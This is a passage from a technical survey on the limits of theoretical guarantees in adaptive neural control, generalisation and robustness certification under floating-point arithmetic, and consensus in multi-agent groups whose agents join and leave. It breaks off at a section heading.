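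The simulation by Akbari and colleagues shows how demanding the assumption of bounded weights can be. They gave no value for the bound, but their equations imply a lower limit. The simulated state starts about 8 units from the desired path, so their proof requires the network to be accurate in a region that includes the point (0, 9, 0). One component of the unknown function contains the square of exp(x₂), which is about 66 million at that point. The network's last hidden layer has ten neurons with outputs between −1 and 1. The ideal weights would therefore need a norm above 20 million to reproduce a value of that size to within 1.5, the strength they chose for the fixed term.

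The starting weights had a norm of a few hundred at most, so the starting weight error would also be about 20 million. With a learning rate of 100, the region would then have to extend for millions of units, where the function is even larger. No weight bound satisfies all the conditions at once, so the theorem does not cover this simulation. The controller still followed the path fairly closely, with a root-mean-square error of 0.81. This is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the state presumably stayed far from those extreme values.

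Inanc and colleagues simulated a pitch controller for a Boeing 747 in which a network trained in advance assists a small adaptive network. Their proof requires a positive leakage gain and a large enough gain on an extra term that counters approximation errors. They set both gains to zero in the simulation, so they tested a different controller from the one in their theorem.

Both simulations were also short. Akbari and colleagues simulated 10 seconds, and Inanc and colleagues simulated 110 seconds. That is long enough to show that a controller learns quickly, but the drift calculated above took hours or months to become dangerous.

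Random noise can also break the assumption that the state stays in the region. The argument about first reaching the edge requires that V never rise, but a run of unlucky noise can raise V and push the state out. Akbari, Nino and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, point out that several earlier studies did not estimate this risk. Some also assumed that the noise disappears once tracking is perfect, which is unrealistic for most machines.

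Their own controller uses three networks and does not assume that noise disappears. They prove that the tracking error is uniformly ultimately bounded in probability, and relate the chance of leaving the region to the starting value of V and the size of the final error region. Even a small chance per hour of leaving the region adds up for a machine that runs continuously.

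## Weight norms, generalisation bounds and robustness certificates

Once training is over, a network's weights are fixed and can be measured, whereas a controller that learns while it runs needs a limit on its future weights. Researchers use these measurements to prove generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, and robustness certificates, which prove that no input change up to a stated size alters the network's answer. Both can start from a limit on how strongly the network magnifies a change in its input, but for ordinary networks the limit that is easy to compute is far too high.

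### How layer norms multiply

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies ReLU to each result. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Adding constants leaves the distance between two inputs unchanged, and ReLU never increases it, so a layer can magnify a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the whole network can magnify a change.

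Suppose a network has two inputs. The first layer multiplies them by 3 and 0.5, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. The layers' spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the product is 6. But the whole network multiplies the first input by 1.5 and the second by 1, so its true Lipschitz constant is only 1.5. The product would equal the true constant only if both layers stretched the same direction most. If the network repeated this pair of layers ten times, the product would be about 60 million and the true constant about 58.

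ReLU adds a second source of error. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. Each of the two layers has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because only one unit is active at a time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound holds for any activation that never increases distances, and so does not use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. If the two units computed absolute values instead, the output would be 2|x| and the bound would be exact.

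Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, as *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Measuring how sensitive the network is around real data gives a lower bound, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports upper and lower bounds for one trained network. The product was 997.54, a method that needs more computation lowered the upper bound to 406.72, and the largest value observed on data was 27.93. The true constant therefore lies between 27.93 and 406.72. For a second network, the product was 727.09 and the largest observed value was 19.28.

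### The spectral-norm bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the product to limit the error rate on new data. Their theorem involves the margin, which is the score a network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. If the n training examples and the new example are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

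error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln(d) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values, d is the width of the widest layer, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For a ReLU network, R is the product of the spectral norms times a correction factor, which depends on how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix such as zero. If the inputs are of similar size, ‖X‖ grows like √n, so the main term shrinks like 1/√n as long as R and γ stay fixed.

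The theorem holds for every network and every margin at once, so it doesn't require a cap on the weights before training. It still holds when the weights are large, but its bound on the error rate can then exceed 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because every possible error rate satisfies it.

Dividing by γ is necessary because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both R and every margin by 10 but changes no decision. When Bartlett and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test error and training error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. The measure also distinguished real learning from memorising. The margins were much smaller relative to the norms when the labels were random,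 so that nothing learned from them would carry over to new images. Bartlett and colleagues therefore used their theorem to compare learning tasks, not to predict the numerical error rate.

### When more data makes the bound worse

The bound can only explain why networks do well on new data if it improves when their performance on new data improves. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether it does by varying the size of the training set. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer to recognise MNIST handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10, so γ was the same for every training set.

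| Quantity | Growth with the number of training examples m | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^−0.43 | falls to about a third |
| Product of spectral norms | roughly m | about 10 times larger |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least m^0.4 | at least 2.5 times larger |
| Generalisation bounds | at least m^0.68 | at least 4.8 times larger |

In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and in a similar one by other researchers, the numerator grew faster than the denominator, so the theoretical limit on the error rose while the actual error fell. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples, so the exact rates depend on how the network is trained. But practitioners can also get good results with small batches, and the norms don't explain those results.

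Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. It provides a guarantee for the trained network by establishing one for a whole set of networks at once. For a typical dataset, every network in the set must have nearly the same error on that dataset as on new data.

Nagarajan and Kolter construct cases where this requirement fails even for the smallest reasonable set, the networks that training produces. In these cases, a network trained on one dataset has a low error rate on new data, say 1%, yet misclassifies every example in another dataset that looks just as typical. The gap on that second dataset is 99 percentage points, so any uniform convergence bound must be at least that large. The network still generalises well because the examples it gets wrong are rare. The proof covers particular linear classifiers and networks trained by gradient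 descent, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work when training explicitly restrains the weights.

### Counting bits instead of norms

Another approach measures a model by the length of its shortest known description. Take a single classifier chosen before anyone sees the data. With n independent examples, the probability that its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). At most 2ᴸ classifiers have a description of exactly L bits, so the probability that any of them exceeds the gap is at most 2ᴸ × exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

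t = √( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With a million examples, a classifier that fits into 100,000 bits has a generalisation gap of at most about 19 percentage points. For a classifier with a million 32-bit weights, the bound is 333 points, which is vacuous. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so a network with enormous norms can still have a small bound if its description is short.

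In 2018 Zhou and colleagues used standard compression methods to get the first informative bound for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts this work and notes that all such bounds hold for the compressed network and may not hold for the original. Later researchers compressed models further by restricting training to a small number of directions and rounding the weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this history up to the first bounds for language models in 2024.

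Generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for language models because words in a text are not independent. Whole documents can be treated as the independent examples instead, but a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. For the bound to be useful, the model must be compressed more than a hundredfold, and this ruins its performance.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, avoid the problem by counting tokens. For every token in the training text, they compare a model's actual loss with its expected loss if someone redrew that token after the same preceding text. Whatever came before, the difference averages zero. A sequence with this property obeys concentration theorems much like those for independent data, so the proof works for dependent tokens. The resulting gap is at most

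C·ln V + s√C + √(2C) + q, where C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits stored per parameter and V the vocabulary size. The quantity s measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and q is the loss added by rounding the weights to b bits.

For a typical case, Finzi and colleagues take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A training loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing at random between about 7 equally likely tokens. Adding the gap gives an upper limit of 3.8 nats, or about 45 tokens. This guarantee is loose but still informative, since random guessing would correspond to 50,000 tokens.

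Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound at 4 bits per parameter for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They excluded the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. Among the others, both the bound and the actual loss improved with model size. The bound's largest term, C·ln V, stayed constant because it depends on the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter, which were both fixed.

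A better compressor shrinks that term. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model through its training instead of its weights. A student model proposes batches of text, sampled from its own distribution with random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a known seed. A teacher model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The list of picks is enough to rebuild the student exactly, and each pick takes few bits when the two models' distributions are close.

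For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description took about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers the sum of the two largest terms in the formula above from about 2.0 nats to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for billion-parameter language models, better even than those a hypothetical 4-bit compressor would give with no loss of accuracy. The method also captures overfitting. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened because the description kept getting longer.

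The guarantee applies to the student, a copy of the teacher that behaves somewhat differently. Writing out the full description would take impractically long, but computing its length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Knowing the length is enough for a theorem, which only requires that a short description exists.

These guarantees are still weak for a language model in use. The theorem of Finzi and colleagues keeps the preceding text fixed and resamples only the next token, so it does not cover a prompt that wasn't in the training data, let alone a shift in what users ask. It also bounds the loss on text that people wrote, but a model can predict such text well and still generate poor text.

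### From margin to certified radius

A robustness certificate concerns one input at a time and needs no assumption about where that input came from. Suppose a network's score vector has Lipschitz constant L, measuring distances with the ordinary Euclidean norm. If the input changes by a vector of length r, the scores move by a vector of length at most Lr. The most damaging movement lowers the winning score and raises its closest rival by equal amounts. Each then moves by Lr/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The winner cannot change as long as this is less than the margin, which gives the certified radius

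r = margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is now the winning score minus the second-highest one.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also states the theorem for other ways of measuring distance. The theorem is attractive because, once L is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network, whereas deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust around an input is NP-complete.

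The weakness is again the value of L. For a margin of 10 and the product of 997.54 measured above, the certified radius is 0.007. If the true L were as low as the largest observed value, 27.93, the radius would be 0.25. Brau and colleagues add that a better estimate of L is not enough, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary far from the data. Training must also produce large margins while limiting L.

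The usual method is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are especially suitable because they preserve the length of every vector, which removes the mismatch between layers that inflated the product in the earlier example. Training steps normally destroy orthogonality. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses update steps that keep the matrices almost orthogonal, then replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after each pass through the data. This enforces the assumption that the proof needs, as projection does in an adaptive controller.

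Hu and colleagues combine information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the features to neighbouring positions. They proved that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. Most earlier networks of this type had no more than 32 million parameters. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and increased the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1 by up to 8%.

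Language models have not reached this point. Attention, which a transformer uses to relate words to each other, has no simple Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports transformers of up to 145 million parameters with constrained weights. One with a Lipschitz constant below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text, and one with a constant below 2 correctly predicted 60% in Shakespeare, a much narrower task.

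### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes that no attacker has tried, but the Euclidean norm is a poor measure of what people notice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a common test radius is 0.141 when each number lies between 0 and 1. That radius allows a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 if only one number changes, but only 0.65 of a level if all 3,072 change equally. Brightening the whole image by one level, which nobody would see, therefore falls outside the certificate. Small rotations and shifts can also exceed the radius by changing many pixels at once, although the object stays the same.

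A certificate also proves only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input remains confidently wrong in its neighbourhood. Published results therefore usually give certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. Unlike an individual certificate, this percentage depends on the test set and can fall when the mix of inputs changes.

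### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The derivation above treats the scores as exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and round after every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. The order of operations then decides the result:

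(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

The order in which numbers are added doesn't affect the sum in real arithmetic, but it can in floating-point arithmetic. A network adds thousands of products in every layer, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can even vary between runs.

Floating-point errors can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate, even though L is usually an overestimate and so leaves some slack. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier whose code had been formally verified and the three ordinary image classifiers on which its developers had tested it. For each classifier, he found pairs of inputs that lay within the certified radius of each other but were classified differently.

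At 32 bits these false certificates had radii far too small to matter in practice, and at 64 bits the radii were even smaller. At 16 bits, where rounding is much coarser, false certificates were easier to find and some had radii large enough to matter. Murray had to search close to a decision boundary to find these inputs, so they do not show how often a natural photograph would receive a false certificate. He notes Jia and Rinard's earlier finding that complete verifiers gave false answers at much larger radii. Those verifiers are designed to settle every case exactly, which leaves no margin for rounding error.

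### The corrected certificate

Murray then proved a theorem that allows for rounding. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, so that the √2 is already included, and let ε be the radius to certify. In real arithmetic the condition is margin − Lε > 0. The corrected condition is

computed margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within distance ε. The true margin at the original input may be smaller than the computed one by up to E₁. Moving to another input within that distance can reduce the true margin by up to Lε, and rounding there can reduce the computed margin by up to E₂. If the computed margin at the original input is greater than E₁ + Lε + E₂, the computer gives the same answer at both inputs.

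The error limits grow through the network layer by layer:

Dₖ = αₖ × Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ,

where Dₖ limits the error after layer k, βₖ is the new rounding error in that layer, and αₖ is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm. An error in the first layer can therefore grow by roughly the product of all later norms. Large norms weaken a certificate twice, once through L and once through rounding. The proof also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Murray had a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, verify the main results.

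He applied the test to 10,000 images per classifier at 32 bits. It rejected all the false certificates he had constructed and took between 0.8 and 1.4 milliseconds per image.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified, assuming real arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
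| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The correction is minor for the two simpler datasets, but it more than doubles the margin that a CIFAR-10 image needs. The theorem assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and acts in the harmful direction, while real errors partly cancel, so it doesn't follow that 27% of the CIFAR-10 images had false certificates. Even for the three-number sum above, the standard worst-case formula allows an error of about 24, but the actual error is at most 1.

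Before deployment, the tester can recover part of the loss by running the original input again at 64 bits and measuring most of its rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. With this method, 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 35.95% under real arithmetic. The measurement cannot replace E₂, because that term covers infinitely many untested inputs.

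At 16 bits, the corrected test certified no images from the standard test sets. The worst-case error in a sum of n products, relative to the combined size of the terms, is roughly n times the rounding error of a single operation. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.02% at 32 bits and 150% at 16 bits. The theorem therefore provides no useful guarantee at the precision where false certificates are most serious. This matters for large networks, which developers often run at low precision to save time and memory. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks whose activations introduce no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, and it assumes that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules.

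### Networks built to mislead a verifier

In Murray's examples, developers had trained the networks in good faith, and rounding changed the networks' scores only slightly. Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a network's behaviour in deployment can differ arbitrarily from that of its real-number version, depending on the numerical precision and the order of operations. They then tested eight well-known verifiers on networks they had manipulated to produce such differences. Every verifier approved at least one network that could misbehave when deployed.

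Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed system might give. Many of the verifiers already handled their own rounding errors carefully, but only to bound the exact result. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not make it practically sound either, because it would still ignore the rounding errors in the deployed network.

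A developer who trained the network can treat rounding as a small error and subtract an allowance for it, as Murray does. But if the network came from an untrusted source, the developer cannot assume the error is small and has to verify the computation exactly as the deployed system will perform it.

Szász and colleagues show when a verifier can reliably bound the result a deployed system computes. If the system always adds numbers in the same known order, the verifier can follow that order with intervals, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the final interval contains the deployed result. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the orders that give the most extreme results, and they suspect that finding these is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, may be easier to verify because its rounding errors have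 a known limit. Otherwise, practical soundness depends on strong assumptions about the deployment environment. An operator can enforce a fixed order, which usually slows the system, but a new chip, a library update or a different batch size may change the order and invalidate the proof.

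## Convergence proofs for a fixed number of agents

Some guarantees concern a group of agents instead of a single network or controller. Sensors may have to agree on an average temperature, or robots may have to divide a warehouse between them. Most proofs that such a group succeeds assume that no agent joins or leaves during the task.

### Averaging in pairs

In average consensus, each agent starts with a number, and all agents must reach the mean of the starting numbers without a central computer. One simple method is random pairwise averaging, a form of gossip in which two agents chosen at random both replace their numbers with the average of the two.

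To prove that this works, let n agents hold x₁, …, xₙ with mean m, and measure their disagreement by

D = Σ (xᵢ − m)².

When agents i and j meet, the sum of all the numbers doesn't change, so m doesn't either. D falls by (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2, because xᵢ² + xⱼ² becomes (xᵢ + xⱼ)²/2. The squared differences of all n(n−1)/2 pairs add up to nD, so the average squared difference is 2D/(n−1), and the expected fall in D is half of that. Therefore

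expected D after a meeting = (1 − 1/(n−1)) × D.

After t meetings, the expected disagreement is at most (1 − 1/(n−1))ᵗ times its starting value, which goes to zero. Since the disagreement D never rises, it also goes to zero with probability 1. A hundred agents need about 680 meetings, or 14 per agent, to cut the expected disagreement a thousandfold. Some versions of the theorem have the factor 1 − 1/n because they let an agent be paired with itself, so on average one meeting in n changes nothing.

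The proof needs the same n agents throughout. It shows that the final value equals the mean of the starting numbers because the sum never changes, but an agent that leaves removes its number from the sum. The proof also multiplies the same factor t times, which is valid only if nothing adds disagreement between meetings, and a new agent usually adds some.

### An error that nobody can see

Suppose four agents start at 0, 0, 0 and 8. Their mean is 2 and their disagreement D is 48. Each meeting reduces the expected disagreement by a third, so it is below 0.015 after 20 meetings, and all four values are soon close enough to 2 for any practical purpose.

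Now the agent that started at 8 leaves. The average of the remaining agents' starting numbers is 0, but all three hold 2. Their disagreement is zero, so further meetings change nothing. They are in the same state as three agents that all started at 2, for whom 2 would be the right answer. No rule based only on the current numbers can distinguish the two cases.

Arrivals do less harm to this method than departures, which can cause an error that averaging preserves. If a fifth agent had joined the original four with the number 12, the numbers would have been 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, which still have the correct mean of 4. Averaging in further meetings would have removed the disagreement caused by the new agent.

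The departing agent can prevent the error by sending a correction. *Average Consensus over Directed Networks in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Acknowledgement Feedback* (Makridis, Grammenos and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm in which each agent remembers the number it joined with. When it leaves, it sends its neighbours its current number minus that one, here 2 − 8 = −6. If it splits this equally among the other three, each of them moves from 2 to 0. So that the algorithm also works when some links carry messages in only one direction, each agent keeps a second number, which starts at 1 and goes through the same steps, and uses the ratio of the two as its estimate.

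Makridis and colleagues prove that the numbers held by the agents present always have the same sum as those agents' starting numbers. The estimates therefore converge to the correct average once arrivals and departures stop. In a simulation that began with 100 agents, the error jumped whenever membership changed, then fell to the limit of the computer's precision during 20-step periods without changes. The proof requires every agent to be reachable from every other at all times, and every departing agent to send its correction. An agent that crashes would not send its correction, and a malicious one could send a false correction.

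*Distributed Quantized Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Dynamic Communication Links* (2025) addresses another practical limit, the small amount of data that links can carry. Its algorithm reaches a rounded version of the average in finite time with probability 1.

### Groups that never stop changing

An open multi-agent system is a group that agents may join or leave while it operates. If the time between changes is long compared with the time the agents need to agree, the fixed-group theorem applies between changes. But large groups tend to have more arrivals and departures, and may never go long enough without one to converge.

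Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated how much disagreement then remains. In their first model, each event is a replacement with probability p and a meeting otherwise. A replacement removes a random agent and adds one with a fresh random number of variance σ². Let v = D/n be the average squared distance from the group's mean. In a large group, each event of either kind removes about v/n on average, since a meeting averages that much away and a departing agent takes that much with it. Only a replacement adds anything, about σ²/n. The two balance when

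v = pσ².

The exact result for n agents is v = σ² × 2p(n−1)/(p + 2n − 1). With 25 agents and one replacement in every 20 events (p = 0.05), v settles at 4.9% of σ², so the agents' numbers are typically spread about 22% as widely as those of newcomers.

In the second model, agents join but never leave. If a fixed share p of events are arrivals, v again approaches pσ². With five meetings per arrival, v approaches σ²/6, or 17% of σ². If all the agents had been present from the start and held the same total number of meetings, v would be only about e⁻⁵σ², or 0.7% of σ². Agents have taken part in ten meetings on average in both cases, but recent arrivals in the growing group have had hardly any. The disagreement disappears only if arrivals become an ever smaller share of events, for example when agents arrive at a constant rate while meetings become more frequent as the group grows.

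Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, extended the theory to groups whose size rises and falls. Agents arrive at a constant rate, and each has the same chance per hour of leaving. If there are γ meetings per departure, the expected disagreement eventually stays below σ²/γ. With 20 meetings per departure, it stays below 5% of σ². In simulations of groups with about 20 members, the bound was accurate unless meetings were rare. Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues found that σ²/(γ + 1) matched the simulations much better, but they have not proved it.

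These theorems give averages over many possible histories, so a particular group can do worse at a particular time. They also measure disagreement rather than error, so the three agents stuck at 2 would have zero disagreement despite being wrong.

### The smallest achievable error

Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, asked how small any algorithm could make the error in a group of fixed size N whose agents are replaced at random. The error is the gap between each agent's estimate and the true average of the starting values of the agents present. To get a limit that applies to every algorithm, they assumed the agents had unlimited memory, a shared clock, and knowledge of N and of all the rates and distributions.

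Even these agents have to rely on old information. Suppose an agent last heard a colleague's number, Z, some time ago, and the colleague is still in the group with probability q. If a newcomer has replaced the colleague, the newcomer's number is unknown, with mean 0 and variance σ². The best estimate of the current number is qZ, with an expected squared error of (1 − q²)σ². As the information ages, q falls and the error approaches σ².

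If each agent receives the current numbers of all the others r times, on average, in the time an agent typically stays, combining these errors gives

expected squared error ≥ (N−1)/N² × σ² / (1 + r/2).

For ten agents that never communicate, the right-hand side is 0.09σ², which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3σ. With 20 complete updates per stay, it is 0.008σ², a typical error of 0.09σ. More communication lowers the limit further, but the limit reaches zero only if updates become infinitely frequent or replacements stop.

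When agents can only communicate in pairs, the lower limit on error is higher because information takes time to spread. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx model this spread as an infection that passes between agents when they meet and dies out as newcomers replace the agents that carry it. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents, the error of ordinary pairwise averaging was considerably larger than this limit and hardly depended on the size of the group, while the limit falls as the group grows. Part of the gap may be unavoidable for practical algorithms, which usually lack information about the group's size and membership.

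### Arrivals and departures as disturbances

Convergence to an exact answer is the wrong goal for a group that keeps changing, so theorists have replaced it with two others. One is that the error enters a known range and stays there while agents come and go. The other, called eventual correctness, is that the group reaches the right answer if the changes stop. The algorithm of Makridis and colleagues is eventually correct.

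Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, proved a theorem of the first kind. At each moment, consider the state in which the group would settle if its membership were frozen. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Without arrivals or departures, each step multiplies the distance to this target state by at most γ, which is below 1.
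- The target moves by at most B per step.
- Newcomers add at most H to the distance when they join.
- The group never shrinks by more than a factor β² in one step, where β is greater than γ.

Distances here are root-mean-square values per agent, so that groups of different sizes can be compared. Adding up the effects gives

new distance ≤ (γ/β) × old distance + B + H.

Repeating this step brings the distance down towards R = (B + H)/(1 − γ/β), whatever the starting point. Uniform ultimate boundedness in adaptive control is the same kind of guarantee, with disturbances such as wind in place of arrivals and departures.

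The theorem covers an algorithm that fixes the problem in the four-agent example without any message from the departing agent. At every step, each agent moves its number towards its neighbours' numbers and slightly back towards its own starting number. Suppose all four agents are neighbours, and each step closes a tenth of every gap. The pull towards their starting numbers makes them settle at 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 and 3.2 instead of the exact answer, 2. When the agent that started at 8 leaves, its influence fades because the same pull moves the other three towards 0 by 10% per step. After 20 steps they are below 0.2.

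The guaranteed range can be far too wide to be useful. Franceschelli and Frasca simulated a network of initially 200 agents whose input signals lay between 0 and 1. They report a radius R of 17.4, but their formula gives 19.7 for the values they list. An agent that ignored the others and reported its own signal would be wrong by at most 1. The agents started from random values between −5,000 and 5,000, so the distance was far above R at first. Once this initial error died away, the distance stayed well below R. The error was bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but R was almost no help in estimating its size.

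Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Consensus Tracking of Perturbed Open Multi-Agent Systems with Repelling Antagonistic Interactions* (Xue, Xiong and Song, 2025) models each arrival or departure as a switch to a system of a different size and a sudden jump in its state. It allows some agents to push others' values away and the network to be disconnected at times. *Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Digraphs* (2026) describes an earlier stability theorem that requires a limit on how often membership changes on average, and studies networks in which links can also switch between cooperative and antagonistic.

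### Finding a maximum when its holder leaves

Agents may need the largest number in the group instead of the average, for example to find the sensor with the most battery power. In a fixed group, each agent starts with its own number as its estimate, and when two agents meet, both adopt the larger of their estimates. If four agents start at 0, 0, 0 and 8, all of them soon hold 8. If the agent that started at 8 then leaves, the other three keep 8 forever, because this rule never lowers an estimate.

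*MAX-consensus in open multi-agent systems with gossip interactions* (Abdelrahim, Hendrickx and Heemels, 2017) gives one algorithm for agents that can send a last message before leaving and another for agents that leave without warning.

When departing agents can send a last message, each agent keeps a counter, initially 0, that shows how up to date it is about departures. A departing agent sends its counter to one other agent. If the recipient's counter is no higher than the departing agent's, the recipient resets its estimate to its own number and sets its counter to one more than that value. When two agents with different counters meet, the one with the lower counter discards its estimate, offers only its own number for comparison, and copies the higher counter.

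In the example, the departing agent informs agent A, which resets its estimate to 0 and its counter to 1. When A meets B, which still holds 8 with a counter of 0, B drops the 8, and both hold 0 with a counter of 1. The 8 can't return to A, because A accepts estimates only from agents whose counters are at least as high as its own. The proof shows that agents with the highest counter always hold the number of an agent that is still present. Once membership stops changing, the highest counter spreads to every agent, and they all reach the correct maximum.

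If agents can leave without sending a last message, each agent records the age of its estimate of the maximum. The age is 0 if the estimate is the agent's own number, and otherwise rises by one at each of the agent's meetings. An agent that adopts an estimate also adopts its age. When the age reaches a threshold, the agent discards the estimate and starts again from its own number. Copies of a departed agent's number only get older, while the agent that holds the true maximum keeps supplying fresh copies of it.

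The threshold is hard to choose. Abdelrahim and colleagues simulated 25 agents and removed the one with the highest number, 936, after all of them had found it. With a last message, the group agreed on the new maximum of 815 in 137 steps. Without one, it took 506 steps with a threshold of 40, and afterwards some agents occasionally discarded the correct answer because they had not heard a fresh copy for too long. A threshold of 200 makes such false alarms much less likely, but recovery took 2,439 steps. The gap widened in larger groups, for which Abdelrahim and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1 times the number of agents:

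| Agents | Steps to recover, with a last message | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 64 |
| 30 | 194 | 599 |
| 50 | 246 | 1,885 |
| 100 | 628 | 6,580 |

The second method's guarantee is also weaker. After membership stops changing, each agent is correct with high probability rather than certainty, and only if the threshold is large enough for the size of the group. The agents must therefore know an upper limit on their number, so part of the fixed-population assumption remains. Some uncertainty is inevitable, because when agents stop hearing from the holder of the maximum, they can't tell whether it has left or just hasn't met anyone recently.

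### Other learners as part of the environment

The agents discussed so far follow rules that a designer wrote. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards. The classic convergence proofs for a single learner assume a stationary environment, meaning that the probability of each outcome depends only on the situation and the action.

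Other learners break this assumption. Suppose robots A and B share a doorway. From A's point of view, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome | situation, A's action) = Σ P(B's action | situation) × P(outcome | situation, both actions),

where the sum runs over B's possible actions. The laws of physics fix the last factor, but the one before it is B's policy, and it changes as B learns. If B waits at the door 90% of the time, A gets through on 90% of its attempts and learns to go first. If B then learns to wait only 20% of the time, A's success rate falls to 20%. A's estimate of 90% is now wrong, however many attempts it was based on. A's response changes B's environment in turn, and the two may chase each other without settling.

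Freezing every policy after training makes the environment stationary again, but only for that team. Replacing B with another robot changes the same factor in the formula, and adding a third robot introduces a new factor. A common approach trains the agents with information about the whole team, then has each act on its own observations. This helps with learning, but *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) points out that such methods typically assume a fixed team.

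### Replacing the group with an infinite one

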